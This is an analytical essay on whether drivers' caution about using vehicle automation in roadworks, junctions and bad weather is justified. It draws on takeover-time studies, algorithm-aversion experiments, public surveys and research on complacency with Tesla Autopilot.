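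The Purdue participants, who drove through simulated roadworks, had no such figures. Jeevanandam and Jain told them that the automation needed time to adapt to the driving conditions, which may have made it sound unfinished. Each participant drove through a construction zone in the practice drive so that they could judge their own ability to handle one. They therefore had some idea of *p_h* but almost none of *p_a*.

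The main drive couldn't have taught participants much more. A participant who watched the automation steer perfectly through ten sets of roadworks could rule out, at 95% confidence, only error rates above about one in four. Given what they knew, it was therefore defensible for participants to lose trust in the automation at the roadworks, although it made no errors there. They may not have reasoned this way, though, and may simply have found the animated workers alarming.

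### Why rescues fail more often on hard roads

The other half of the case concerns *s*. Even if the automation were as reliable at a busy junction as on a motorway, the driver might be less able to take over safely when it failed.

The simplest reason for caution is that a supervising driver has little time to step in if the car makes a mistake. Say the car is approaching a junction at 30 km/h and has to stop for a crossing cyclist. A driver braking gently, at 3 metres per second squared, would start about 11.6 metres before the stopping point. Braking as hard as a dry road allows, at about 8 metres per second squared, takes 4.3 metres. The supervising driver can't be sure that the car has failed to detect the cyclist until it passes the 11.6-metre point without slowing, and it reaches the 4.3-metre point 0.9 seconds later. In that time she has to notice, decide and press the pedal. On a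 wet road where the hardest possible braking is 5 metres per second squared, she has less than 0.6 seconds.

A driver supervising an automated car has to wait past the point where she would have braked to find out whether the car will brake for a cyclist. If she were driving the car herself, she wouldn't have to wait, because she would know whether she had seen the cyclist. Keeping a foot over the pedal lets her react faster, but she still doesn't know what the car has detected. A display might show her, if she had time to look at it. She could also brake before she knows, but that amounts to taking over.

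By contrast, a car that drifts slowly towards a lane marking on a wide, empty motorway may leave her several seconds.

In *Transfer from Highly Automated to Manual Control*, Schwarz, Brown and colleagues describe a test-track study for NHTSA in which drivers took 2.3 seconds on average to respond to an urgent alert to take over when there was no external threat, and 2.1 seconds when there was one. They took 17 seconds to respond to an alert that built up in stages, perhaps because it came with a countdown. Two seconds is quick, but the car at the junction would travel about 17 metres in that time.

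Peng, Chen and Chen (2022), in *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk*, timed takeovers in more detail. In a simulator, 30 people watched videos while their car followed another at 80 km/h on a motorway. When the car asked them to take over, they had to press a button and then drive. Each person did this 18 times, in clear weather or light fog, at three following distances, with the car in front holding its speed, braking moderately or braking hard. On average, people took 3.12 seconds to press the button and another 3.89 seconds to steer or use a pedal. The second delay ranged from almost nothing to 21 seconds.

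Two results from this experiment count against the claim that *s* falls whenever conditions get worse. Light fog, with visibility of 140 metres, made no significant difference to either time. People also acted faster when the situation was more urgent, taking 5.29 seconds to act after pressing the button when the car ahead held its speed but 2.73 seconds when it braked hard. Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues, in *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, cite a meta-analysis of 129 studies that also links greater urgency to quicker takeovers.

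In the experiment by Peng and colleagues, the car always issued a takeover request, so no driver had to notice a failure in the fog unaided. Fog might make a driver slower to see that the car is heading for a cyclist, even if it does not make her slower to press the button after a request. At Level 2, she may have to notice the danger without an alert.

Following the car ahead closely also seems to make takeovers more demanding. In *Physiological indicators of driver workload during car-following scenarios and takeovers*, drivers completed two drives of about 18 minutes in a car that followed the one ahead by either 0.5 or 1.5 seconds. The results indicated that the shorter gap can significantly increase drivers' workload when they take over.

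### Regaining the wheel and regaining awareness

A driver can have her hands on the wheel within two or three seconds and still not know what is around her. Peng and colleagues counted drivers as back in control once they had turned the wheel more than two degrees or pressed a pedal more than a tenth of the way down, but a driver who has done either may not have noticed a motorcycle alongside.

Schwarz and colleagues followed drivers for longer after each takeover. They put 20 people in a large moving simulator at the University of Iowa for two half-hour drives with conditional automation (Level 3), during which they answered trivia questions on a tablet while the car drove. In one drive, the car handled roadworks, missing lane lines and a sharp curve by itself. In the other, it alerted the driver to take over ten seconds before each one. The researchers measured speed, steering, lane position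 and gaze in five-second slices for up to a minute. After physically taking over, drivers needed 15 to 25 seconds to return to their normal driving. Earlier work cited in the study suggests that drivers can take up to 40 seconds to steady the car completely.

The driver approaching the roadworks at 100 km/h takes 29 seconds to cover the 800 metres from the sign to the cones. If she takes over at the sign, she can be driving normally by the first cone. If she waits until the car makes a mistake among the cones, she may cover another 400 to 700 metres before she is driving normally, with people working a metre from her mirror. She would probably settle faster than the drivers in Iowa, because she has been watching the road and they had been doing trivia. But their car always asked for help in time, and Schwarz and colleagues call a missing request a particularly worrying kind of failure.

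They also summarise a simulator experiment in which drivers had either five or seven seconds' warning of an obstacle. Drivers could take over within a couple of seconds in both cases, but with five seconds' warning they braked more and had less time to check their blind spots. Drivers with seven seconds used the extra two to decide what to do, which measuring takeover time alone wouldn't show.

Researchers have recently tried to measure this directly. In *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025), drivers in a simulator took over nine times, across three traffic densities and three side tasks. The study assessed their awareness of the situation and their spare mental capacity, and scored the quality of each takeover separately from its speed. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) describes an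 experiment at Delft University of Technology with nine takeovers, each starting seven seconds before the car would have crashed. Afterwards, drivers said how much more or less time they would have liked, up to ten seconds either way.

Drivers also look at the road less during automated driving. In *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes*, Cai, Demir and colleagues (2026) cite a study in which people directed 41% of their gaze at the road during automated driving and 75% when driving manually. After a takeover request, they temporarily directed 40% of their gaze at the instruments, so the alert took attention away from the road just when they needed to look at it. Bazilinskyy and colleagues report from on-road research that drivers' attention to the road ahead can take at least 15 seconds to return to its level in manual driving.

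Some of this happens because Level 3 automation lets drivers look away. But Cai and colleagues asked their 34 drivers only to monitor the drive and respond to requests, and in automated mode the drivers still looked for long periods at the tablet that displayed the car's status.

Bazilinskyy and colleagues tested eight Dutch professionals who train driving examiners and so ought to be good at taking over from an automated system. The assessors sat in the back of a car with a dummy steering wheel and a screen showing the road ahead, while a hidden driver in the front simulated a Level 3 system for traffic jams. They received 88 takeover requests, 34 of them urgent, and responded almost by reflex, looking for the reason only while pressing the buttons or just afterwards. One agreed that his takeover had been a startle reaction.

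The assessors also took over 43 times without a request, often because the car was driving too slowly or leaving a gap that others could cut into. They also wanted to know their "space cushion", the free room around the car, before they might need it. With few exceptions they supervised the system as if it were Level 2. If experts behave like this, caution can't just be a sign of ignorance about driving. But the evidence is weaker than it looks, because the researchers had told the assessors to monitor the system and to take over whenever they thought it necessary, and examiners are perhaps unusually keen on monitoring. The researchers also used a language model to identify the themes in the assessors' recorded comments.

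Almost all of these experiments took place in simulators, where people seem to respond more slowly. Bazilinskyy and colleagues note that response times were shorter on real roads and improved over repeated drives. The exact number of seconds is therefore doubtful. The delay between taking the wheel and driving normally again is better supported, since it appears in both steering and gaze, and also on public roads.

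### The work of watching

Supervising automation well in heavy traffic also takes effort, and drivers seem to underestimate how much. Stapel, Mullakkal-Babu and Happee (2019) tested this in *Automated driving reduces perceived workload, but monitoring causes higher cognitive load*, with 16 drivers in a Tesla Model S on Dutch motorways. Half were Tesla owners who knew Autopilot well, and half were new to automation. Each drove with and without Autopilot on a busy stretch of the Amsterdam ring road with many slip roads, and on a quiet, straight motorway.

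To measure how much attention the drivers had to spare, the researchers played a tone every three to five seconds and asked them to press a button strapped to one finger. People respond more slowly when the main task is harder. With Autopilot on, drivers were 38 milliseconds slower on average than when steering for themselves. They were 64 milliseconds slower on the ring road and 13 on the quiet motorway. This pattern would be expected if supervision gets harder in complex traffic, but with only 14 people's responses, the difference between the roads fell just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.065).

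The Tesla owners, who were used to Autopilot, rated their workload about 23 percentage points lower with it on, while newcomers noticed hardly any difference. Yet the button test suggested that Autopilot left the owners with slightly less mental capacity to spare. A driver who misjudges workload in this way will probably overrate *s*.

The 38-millisecond slowdown is small. A car at 100 km/h travels about a metre in that time, and talking slowed the same drivers by 240 milliseconds. Stapel and colleagues consider the extra load healthy because it suggests that attentive supervisors are staying alert, but they didn't test whether it made drivers worse at taking over from the automation. A safety instructor sat in the passenger seat and the researchers had repeatedly told drivers to stay attentive, so the results describe supervision as it should be done. *Effect of partially automated driving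 on mental workload* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes the wider findings on workload as mixed, and notes that recent research links lower workload to drivers disengaging from the road and picking up their phones.

The driver at the junction gives up little by taking the wheel, because watching the system properly is about as much work as steering. If she finds watching restful, she may not be doing it properly, in which case *s* is lower than she thinks.

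The drivers in Stapel's study also had Autopilot off for more of the time in harder traffic. Newcomers had it off for 9.8% of the automated drive on the ring road and 1.9% on the quiet motorway, while owners had it off for 5.2% and 0.7% respectively. Lane changes explain part of this difference, since drivers made some of them with the automation off.

### Trust weighed against self-confidence

Drivers decide whether to rely on automation without calculating *p_a* and *p_h*. The classic account of how people make this choice comes from John Lee and Neville Moray. Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, studied people running a simulated pasteurisation plant, which they could control by hand or leave to automatic controllers. In a 1994 paper with the same title, Lee and Moray reported that people generally used the automation when their trust in it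 exceeded their confidence in their own manual skill, and otherwise took control themselves.

Lee and Moray's account resembles the decision rule, with trust corresponding to a low *p_a* and self-confidence to a low *p_h*. It also explains how two drivers with the same opinion of a car can treat it differently. In the study by Stapel and colleagues, the Tesla owners reported 92% confidence on the ring road with Autopilot on and 68% when driving manually, while the newcomers reported 63% with Autopilot on and 74% when driving manually. The difference between the groups narrowly missed significance. On Lee and Moray's account, the owners would leave the system on there and the newcomers would steer.

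But the comparison leaves out *s*. A driver who compares the software's ability with her own is asking which of them would do better alone, when she would be there to help it. In the junction example, she would reject any system that errs more than once in 100,000 passages, although with her supervision a system that errs less than once in 20,000 would be safer than manual driving. She would be too cautious about systems with error rates between those two, unless her trust already allows for her ability to step in.

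One objection is that drivers overrate their own skill, so their confidence is a poor guide to *p_h*. Suppose a driver thinks she would crash at the junction once in 100,000 passages, but the true rate is once in 20,000. The break-even error rate for the automation then moves from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 4,000. If the system's actual error rate falls between those two, her overconfidence leads her to take over when she shouldn't. If it is 1 in 1,000, she should take over even given her true crash rate. The objection therefore succeeds only if the automation is already fairly good, which has to be established separately from drivers' overconfidence.

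Overconfidence can also make a driver rely on automation too much. A driver who overrates her reactions at the wheel may also overrate her ability to catch the system's errors. If she believes she catches 80% of them but really catches half, she should rely on the system only if it errs less than once in 50,000 passages. Her overconfidence then makes her leave the automation on when she ought to steer. Which effect is larger will vary from driver to driver, so a general tendency to overrate oneself doesn't show that taking over is a mistake.

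### The risk of taking over

A stronger objection is that taking over is dangerous. The experiments that suggest drivers do badly when they take over late in an emergency also show that they are unsteady after ordinary takeovers, and cautious drivers make many more ordinary takeovers.

In *A Longitudinal Simulator Study to Explore Drivers' Behaviour*, Large, Burnett and colleagues had 49 people drive the same half-hour commute on five consecutive days, with Level 3 automation on the dual carriageway in the middle. The car normally told them to prepare a minute before the handover and to resume control ten seconds before it. Even so, they wandered a good deal within their lane just after taking over. They improved during the week, and advice to check for hazards before taking control also helped. Most had been using their phones, so a driver who is supervising the car and watching the road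 should take over better, but may still not do it perfectly.

The decision rule can take this in. Let *p_t* be the extra chance of a crash caused by the switch to manual control. Taking over is then right only when

*p_h* + *p_t* < *p_a* × (1 − *s*).

If the automation errs once in 1,000 passages and the driver catches 80% of its errors, the right-hand side (the rate of uncaught errors) is 20 in 100,000. Since the risk of driving the junction manually, *p_h*, is 1 in 100,000, the switch could add up to 19 in 100,000 before it cancelled the benefit of taking over. If the automation errs once in 10,000 passages, the right-hand side is 2 in 100,000, and a switch that added 1 in 100,000 would cancel the benefit. A clumsy takeover therefore matters most when the automation's error rate is only slightly above the break-even rate.

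The driver can keep *p_t* small by choosing where to switch. A few seconds of wandering within the lane will usually do no harm on a straight road with nothing beside her, but could kill someone between a row of cones and a lorry. Defenders of the caution therefore stress taking over early. For the same reason, a driver who notices the cones only once she is among them, with the automation steering well, may be safer leaving it on with her hands on the wheel than switching it off there.

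## The view that the caution is unjustified aversion

People who regard the caution as aversion think that drivers judge machines more harshly than they judge people. Suppose a driver's husband clips a cone while driving her through roadworks, and she still lets him drive home. When the car clips a cone with the automation on, she switches the automation off at every set of roadworks for the next year. If he and the car are equally likely to hit another cone, she is treating the same risk differently. If the car is less likely to hit one, her choice puts the road workers in more danger.

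The complaint is that the driver's reaction is disproportionate, which can be true even if the automation isn't very good. She might overreact to the cone when she should steer anyway under the decision rule, and then her bias does no harm. It reduces safety only where the supervised car would drive better than she does. People who hold this view think such situations are common, and that drivers overlook them because they compare the automation with perfect driving rather than their own.

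### Betting against a better forecaster

The best-known evidence comes from forecasting, not driving. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) studied why people often choose a human forecaster over a statistical model that forecasts better. They suspected that people lose confidence in a model unusually fast after seeing it make mistakes.

In their first study, 361 people played the part of a business school admissions officer. They used real application data, such as test scores and interview quality, to estimate how well each student had later done, as a percentile among classmates. A statistical model made the same estimates from the same data. Some people practised on 15 students and saw their own errors, some saw only the model's errors, some saw both, and some saw neither. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for their own estimates or the model's on ten more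 students, with $1 for each estimate within five percentiles of the truth.

Choosing the model would have earned people $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for using their own estimates. Yet people who had seen the model's results were much less likely to choose it than people who hadn't. This was true even of those who had also seen their own errors, which were usually larger. Average confidence in the model, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 3.04 among people who had seen neither set of results and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's. Seeing their own errors did not significantly lower people's confidence in themselves.

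The model's lead in that task was small, and people might have missed it in 15 tries. So Dietvorst and colleagues also had people rank US states by number of airline passengers, a task in which human errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. Seeing the model's results still made people less likely to choose it. Across all five studies, 610 of the 741 people who saw both the model's results and the human ones saw the model do better, yet people who saw both were among the least likely to choose the model. In the smaller of the two airline studies, however, people who had seen the model do better were not significantly less likely to choose it than those who had never seen it perform (*p* = 0.11).

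Pride can't be the whole explanation, because the same thing happened when people chose between the model's forecasts and a stranger's. But drivers always compare the car with themselves, and people did seem less willing to bet on the model against themselves than against a stranger, though the evidence for that difference comes from comparing separate experiments.

People also seemed to apply something like a double standard. Those who had seen the model's results rated their confidence in the model and the human about equally, but most bet on the human. They apparently wanted the model to be clearly better before they would use it.

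When Dietvorst and colleagues paid people for any estimate within 20 percentiles, an easy target, people became more confident in their own forecasts and chose the model less often. If driving worked the same way, drivers would reject automation most on easy roads, where they feel surest of themselves, but they are most reluctant to use it in rain and at roadworks. Algorithm aversion might therefore explain a general reluctance to use automation, but something else has to explain this pattern. Perhaps drivers see more of the automation's mistakes in those conditions, or expect to.

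### The effect of a little control

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, a follow-up published in a journal in 2018, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) tested whether people would accept an imperfect model if they could change its estimates. They told 288 people that a model's estimates of school students' maths scores were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When people had to choose between the model's unaltered estimates and their own, 32% chose the model's. The share was 76% when they could adjust each of the model's estimates by up to 10 percentiles, and 73% when they could overrule 10 of the 20 completely.

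A second study, with 816 people online, varied how far participants could adjust a model's estimates. Only 47% chose to use the model when they couldn't adjust it. The share rose to 71% when they could move each estimate by up to 10 percentiles, 71% for up to 5 and 68% for up to 2. Those allowed 2 percentiles moved the estimates by only 1.33 on average. Participants evidently wanted some control but didn't much care how much. Those who could adjust the estimates also forecast better than those who couldn't, because more of them used the model.

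The participants knew the model's average error but not their own, so some who refused the fixed model may have expected to do better themselves. That would be overconfidence rather than aversion to machines. But overconfidence doesn't explain why so many more people accepted the model when they could adjust its estimates by two percentiles.

A supervising driver has far more control than any of these forecasters, since she can overrule the car at any moment. If the result carries over, people should find partial automation (Level 2) easier to accept than driverless operation (Level 4), and they seem to. The AAA Foundation, a US road-safety research body, found that drivers' preferences shifted towards Level 2 between 2019 and 2025. Auto Dealer Today's *Study* (2018) describes a survey of 1,250 US consumers in which 84% wanted to keep the option of driving themselves and 16% would be comfortable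 in an automated car without it.

The comparison fails because drivers usually overrule the car by taking over completely, which reintroduces all of their own errors. A forecaster who moves a good estimate by two percentiles leaves it mostly intact.

### People who prefer the algorithm

Other experiments point the other way. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, report six in which lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person. They measured this with the weight of advice, which is how far someone moves towards the advice after hearing it:

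weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Someone who first estimates 60, receives advice of 80 and settles on 70 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. People gave too little weight to every kind of advice, but they gave more to advice from algorithms than to advice from other people.

The two sets of findings are compatible. Logg and colleagues' participants made the final decision themselves, which the follow-up on control suggests is important, and they had not just seen a run of errors. Most of Dietvorst and colleagues' participants who had never seen the model err also chose it. So people don't seem to start out disliking algorithms. But Logg and colleagues also found that the preference for algorithms weakened when people chose between the algorithm and their own judgement, and when they had expertise in forecasting. Both findings suggest a weaker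 preference for automation among drivers, who are choosing between the automation and themselves and probably think of themselves as experts.

### From forecasts to cars

A bad forecast in the laboratory lost people a few dollars, while a bad decision at 100 km/h can kill them. Fear may well make people more averse on the road, but it doesn't justify their aversion. The higher stakes help the sceptics less than they seem to, because if the supervised car really is safer, the risk to the driver's life gives her a stronger reason to use it.

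A more serious difference is that drivers have worse evidence. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants could compare the model's errors and their own against the true answers, so those who saw the model do better and still bet against it had little excuse. A driver gets no such comparison, and she would need years of her own trips to learn the automation's error rate.

She may also learn more about software than about a person from the same mistake. Her husband might have clipped the cone because he sneezed. If the car clipped it because its software follows old white lines, it will probably make the same mistake at the next roadworks with old lines, and so will every car that runs the same version. It is then reasonable for her to lose confidence in the car faster than in her husband. But this justifies caution only where old lines are still visible, not a year of steering through all roadworks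 herself, and only until an update fixes the fault.

A forecaster who chooses the model also has nothing more to do, whereas a driver who chooses the automation has to supervise it. Some drivers who seem to reject the automation may just not want to supervise it.

### Why drivers might be especially prone to aversion

*Trust, risk perception, and intention to use autonomous vehicles* (Naiseh, Clark and colleagues, 2024), a review of research on trust in automated vehicles, lists control and familiarity among the factors that shape how risky something feels. People have plenty of both when they drive. In *It Won't Happen to Me*, McKenna (1993) asked people to compare their own chance of being in a road accident with the average person's. They thought they were safer than average as drivers, but not as passengers. The feeling is partly justified, because a person in control can slow down or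 leave a bigger gap. But control can't make most drivers safer than the typical driver, and handing the steering to software puts the driver partly in the passenger's position.

Drivers also tend to overrate their skill. Svenson (1981), in *Are We All Less Risky and More Skillful Than Our Fellow Drivers?*, asked American and Swedish students to rank themselves against the others in their group. About 93% of the Americans and 69% of the Swedes put themselves in the more skilful half. No more than half of a group can be in its top half, although most drivers can have fewer crashes than average if a few terrible drivers raise the average.

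*Majority of UK drivers do not trust fully self-driving cars, survey shows* (Huseyin, 2025) reports similar confidence in a survey of more than 1,000 UK drivers, 73% of whom said they would trust their own judgement more than the car's systems. Bias can't be inferred from this figure alone, because all of these drivers could be right if the systems were poor.

The evidence on blame is mixed. In *Blame Attribution Asymmetry in Human–Automation Cooperation*, Liu and Du (2022) found that people blamed automation more than a human driver for an equivalent crash. But in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad and colleagues (2020) asked about cars in which a person and a machine share control. People mostly blamed whichever one had erred, but when both had, they blamed the machine less than the driver. A typical crash at Level 2 is close to the case in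 which both err, so the owners who worried in interviews about being held responsible may have been right.

News reports might distort drivers' judgement even if drivers have no ill will towards machines. If the press reported every crash by an automated car but only one in a thousand by human drivers, automated cars that crashed a tenth as often per mile would seem a hundred times more dangerous to someone who judged by the number of reports per mile. Anania and colleagues (2018), in *The effects of positive and negative information on consumers' willingness to ride in a driverless vehicle*, found that negative information made people less willing to ride and positive information made them more willing. This shows that such information affects attitudes, but not that people give it too much weight. Vanessa Ton of Cox Automotive, a company that provides services to car dealers, says in Scripps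 News' *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns* that high-profile incidents have slowed progress.

### The surveys of 2026

Most surveys cited as evidence of aversion cover riding in a driverless car, not supervising a Level 2 one. The 71% figure that Bishop reported comes from a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults, conducted from 17 to 23 February 2026. Pew asked how comfortable they would be riding in a driverless car, whether or not they had done so before. 71% answered "not too" or "not at all" comfortable, including 43% who chose "not at all", while 7% said they would be extremely or very comfortable.

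YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars* found Britons the most wary, with 73% uneasy. Auto Express' *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars* describes this as unease about allowing driverless cars on UK roads, but the figures it prints come from a question about riding in one.

| Country | Very or fairly comfortable | Very or fairly uncomfortable |
|---|---|---|
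| Singapore | 43% | 44% |
| Poland | 39% | 41% |
| USA | 31% | 63% |
| Spain | 30% | 61% |
| Italy | 28% | 61% |
| France | 26% | 64% |
| Germany | 26% | 65% |
| Britain | 20% | 73% |

The countries differ a good deal, so a fixed human dislike of machines can't explain the British figure. Safety concerns may not fully explain it either, since Auto Express reports that Britons worried most about jobs, with more than 60% expecting driverless vehicles to affect employment negatively.

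Cox Automotive's survey comes closest to measuring the standard people apply. According to Marketplace's *Americans are warming up to the idea of autonomous vehicles, survey finds*, 64% of people who had never ridden in a robotaxi would want an automated vehicle to be "significantly safer" than a human driver, and 61% were not comfortable riding without a human driver. Neither Marketplace nor Scripps News gives the sample size. "Significantly safer" is a lower standard than perfection. Waymo claims 90% fewer crashes than the average human driver, according to InsideEVs. If that is accurate, its cars already meet most people's idea of significantly safer, and many of these people either don't know it or don't believe it.

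Few surveys ask about demanding conditions, but YouGov did in October 2025, in a survey of 1,000 British adults about driverless taxis. It found that 22% would be comfortable only in good weather, 12% in any conditions and 59% in none. The 22% at least distinguish between conditions, as people with well-calibrated trust would. The 59% seem more likely to be averse without justification, though people who have never seen the system work have little basis for distinguishing. In a June 2026 Greater London Authority survey of 1,053 Londoners, the most common concern, mentioned by 48%, was how the vehicles would respond to unexpected situations. This concern is specifically about performance, so it is not obviously a prejudice.

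### Did riding make people comfortable?

In Pew's survey, people who had already ridden in a driverless car were far more at ease with the idea. Among them, 40% chose "extremely" or "very" comfortable, while only 5% of people without that experience did. If the ride caused the difference, most of the discomfort probably comes from unfamiliarity. But people who were already comfortable are also more likely to have taken a ride.

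If riding changed nobody's mind, Pew's figures would mean that comfortable people were about nine times as likely as everyone else to take a ride. About 5% of adults have ridden, so comfortable riders make up 2% of the population and comfortable non-riders about 4.75%. Roughly 30% of comfortable people have ridden, compared with about 3% of everyone else. Selection might account for a large part of this difference in the few cities with driverless taxis, where rides are optional and enthusiasts seek them out. The 40% comfort figure for riders also rests on only about 250 people.

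Cox asked riders, and Marketplace reports that 83% said their view of automated vehicles had improved. This is better evidence that rides change minds, although people may misremember what they thought before. Everyone who answered had also been willing to get in, so the result is little evidence about people who refuse. The surveys also differ on how many riders there are. Scripps News gives Cox's figure as 18% of Americans, and UPI reports about 10% from Gallup. A robotaxi is only one kind of driverless car, so Cox's figure should be lower than Pew's 5%, but it is more than three times as high. Perhaps Cox's sample was unusual, or people understood the questions differently.

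Comparing places avoids some of the selection bias, because few people choose where to live because of robotaxis. InsideEVs reports a survey of more than 3,000 US consumers in which 52% of those in Waymo's service areas thought robotaxis should be legal, against 34% elsewhere. But Waymo chose those cities, and their residents may already have been keener on technology. Living near the cars also doesn't always reassure people. *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) reports that most of the 1,280 residents surveyed in Los Angeles County, where Waymo operates, were still sceptical about safety. A convincing test would offer free rides by lottery to people who said they were uncomfortable, then compare the winners with the losers.

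Even if such a test showed a large effect, it wouldn't prove that the earlier discomfort was a mistake. By the rule of three, one uneventful ride provides almost no evidence about how often the car makes dangerous errors. A passenger reassured by the ride has become familiar with the car but learned little about its crash rate. If driverless cars are very safe, the ride moved her trust in the right direction, but a ride in a car that crashed ten times as often would have reassured her almost as much.

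### The cost of waiting

*The Enemy of Good* (Kalra and Groves, 2017), a report for the research organisation RAND, makes the best-known argument that demanding too much of automation leads to more deaths. Kalra and Groves modelled US road deaths under many possible futures. In some, driverless cars went on sale once they were 10% safer than the average human driver, and in others the public waited until they were 75% or 90% safer. Early introduction saved more lives in nearly all cases, and the difference could reach hundreds of thousands over several decades. Even slightly safer cars would save lives during the years of waiting, and they may improve faster once they are on the road.

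In a simplified example, a country has 40,000 road deaths a year, and driverless cars could immediately take over half of all driving. If they were 10% safer than human drivers, they would save 2,000 lives a year, or 30,000 over 15 years of waiting for something better. If they were 90% safer by the end of that time, they would then save 18,000 a year. But if crashes by the early cars caused a backlash that led the country to keep the better ones off the road for two extra years, it would lose 36,000 lives, more than the early start had saved. Whether starting early saves lives overall therefore depends partly on how the public reacts to crashes, and a planner would have to allow for people's aversion to machine errors.

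The argument applies much less well to the driver at the roadworks. Kalra and Groves were concerned with when to introduce cars that drive themselves, while the safety of her car depends on how well she supervises it. Taking over for 800 metres doesn't delay the introduction of self-driving cars. Even if her car needed no supervision, "safer than the average driver" would be the wrong test for her, because the average includes people who are drunk or half asleep. If she is sober and crashes half as often as the average driver, a car that is 10% safer than average is nearly twice as dangerous as she is, and she ought to want a significantly safer one. But she may be overestimating how safely she drives, as many of Svenson's students seem to have done.

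People may also want a higher standard for reasons unrelated to their own risk. KPBS's *UCSD study reveals public remains skeptical about driverless vehicles* (2026) describes an analysis of answers from 4,631 US adults, about 85% of whom expected driverless cars to cause job losses. Better-educated and richer people were more willing to ride in the cars but also more likely to think the cars would increase inequality. These people hadn't misunderstood the technology. hi-tech.ua's *Robotaxis still not mainstream* reports a US poll in which 32% would stick with a human driver even if a robotaxi cost less and its safety were certain. Some presumably didn't believe the guarantee, but the rest want something other than safety, so more crash statistics wouldn't change their minds.

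A driver who insists on steering past roadworkers when her supervised car would do it more safely adds to their risk as well as her own, so she can't defend her choice just by saying that she values being in control. A passenger who pays extra for a human driver, by contrast, bears much of the burden of that preference herself.

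## The view that excessive trust is the larger problem

Researchers who study complacency worry less about the driver who sees a roadworks sign and takes over than about the one who is looking at something else after forty uneventful minutes of automated driving. On their account, people start out wary of automation, grow comfortable as the miles pass without trouble, and then stop supervising a car that still depends on them. Reluctance to use the system in demanding conditions would then be a less serious error than excessive trust on long, easy stretches, where few drivers hesitate to switch it on.

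People who hold this view agree with those who defend drivers' caution that drivers are bad at taking over at the last moment, but they add that drivers get worse at it as the automation improves.

### Why good automation is hard to supervise

The classic account, Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), concerns industrial plants and aircraft, not cars. Bainbridge observed that designers who think people are unreliable automate what they can and leave people the rest, which usually means watching the machine and taking over when it fails. She argued that automating the easy work makes the remaining work harder.

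Taking over from automation requires skill, which fades without practice. An operator who has spent months watching a plant run itself may overcorrect when he takes the controls, making the process swing back and forth. He then can't easily tell whether the original fault or his own corrections are causing the swings. He also needs to know what the plant has been doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the process. A driver supervising an automated car may have only a second or two to take over when it heads for traffic cones.

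Watching is also harder than it looks. Bainbridge cites experiments Mackworth published in 1950 as evidence that even highly motivated people can't watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement, which *Multisensor Measurement of Train Driver Mental Fatigue* (2026) defines as becoming less likely to spot rare but relevant events the longer one monitors. Railways have used pedals and buttons to check that train drivers are awake, but drivers can learn to respond by habit while their attention is poor, so other people may not notice the decline.

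Bainbridge concluded that alarms are needed to detect rare faults, and then asked who would notice if the alarm failed. At Level 2, the driver has to notice, because software that follows an old white line raises no alarm.

Half an hour may be the wrong figure for driving, because a motorway is more interesting to watch than a dial. But a driver can follow the traffic with interest without checking how the car is responding to it, and the automation's errors may be very rare.

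*Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (2025) describes complacency as a general expectation that automation will work, held without knowing whether it will. It also mentions the "lumberjack analogy", in which more automation improves routine performance but makes people much worse at monitoring and at responding to failures.

Suppose the automation makes a dangerous error on one trip in 1,000 and the driver catches 99% of its errors. She crashes once in 100,000 trips. An update then cuts the errors to one trip in 10,000, but she now sees so few that she catches only 90% of them, so she still crashes once in 100,000 trips. If she still caught 95%, the update would halve her crashes. Software that erred once in a million trips would be safer than the original even if she caught none of its errors. Bainbridge's irony therefore matters most for systems that err rarely enough for drivers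 to become less attentive but too often to drive unsupervised.

### How drivers change with experience

Nordhoff, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta*, looked for misuse in the same 103 interviews with Tesla users that supplied many of the reasons for switching automation off. Forty-six people described complacency, or failing to monitor Autopilot, and 48 had used it outside its operational design domain. Fifteen mentioned mind-wandering or nodding off, and one user had gone 44 miles on a motorway without looking up.

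Nordhoff and colleagues recorded no complacency with FSD Beta, which also worked in towns. Instead, 25 people said it increased their workload, 19 said it increased their stress, and some compared it to a student driver.

Bainbridge would predict this contrast, since people watched the system that often made mistakes and relaxed with the one that rarely did. But they had used Autopilot for about 27 months on average and FSD Beta for only eight, so they may not have had time to become complacent with FSD Beta. The roads also differed, and one user who had nodded off using FSD said it happened on long highway drives with no other cars around.

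Forty-seven people said they were more aware of their surroundings with Autopilot on, because they no longer had to make small steering corrections. Nordhoff and colleagues doubt that this awareness lasts once drivers start to feel like passengers. The interviews can't settle the matter, because they record what people said about themselves. They also can't show that Autopilot caused all the inattention. One user who answered emails while Autopilot drove said he had always done such things, and had once read a newspaper on his phone in a Honda Civic.

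The word "overtrust" may not fit all of this behaviour either. *I will raise my hand and say 'I over-trust Autopilot'* (Nordhoff and Hagenzieker, 2024) reports from the same interviews that drivers who correctly understood the automation's limits did not always use it properly. Better information might correct a driver's false belief that the car can't miss an obstacle, but it will probably not help much if the driver already knows that it can and reads an email anyway, out of boredom or as a gamble.

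Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2025), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, followed 14 people who had never used partial automation as they drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. Over time, the drivers spent longer looking away from the road and doing other things with Autopilot on, and they triggered more of the car's first-stage attention reminders. They also learned to respond to reminders faster, so fewer warnings escalated in the second half of the month. Sixteen times, a driver ignored the warnings for so long that the car slowed down and locked them out of Autopilot.

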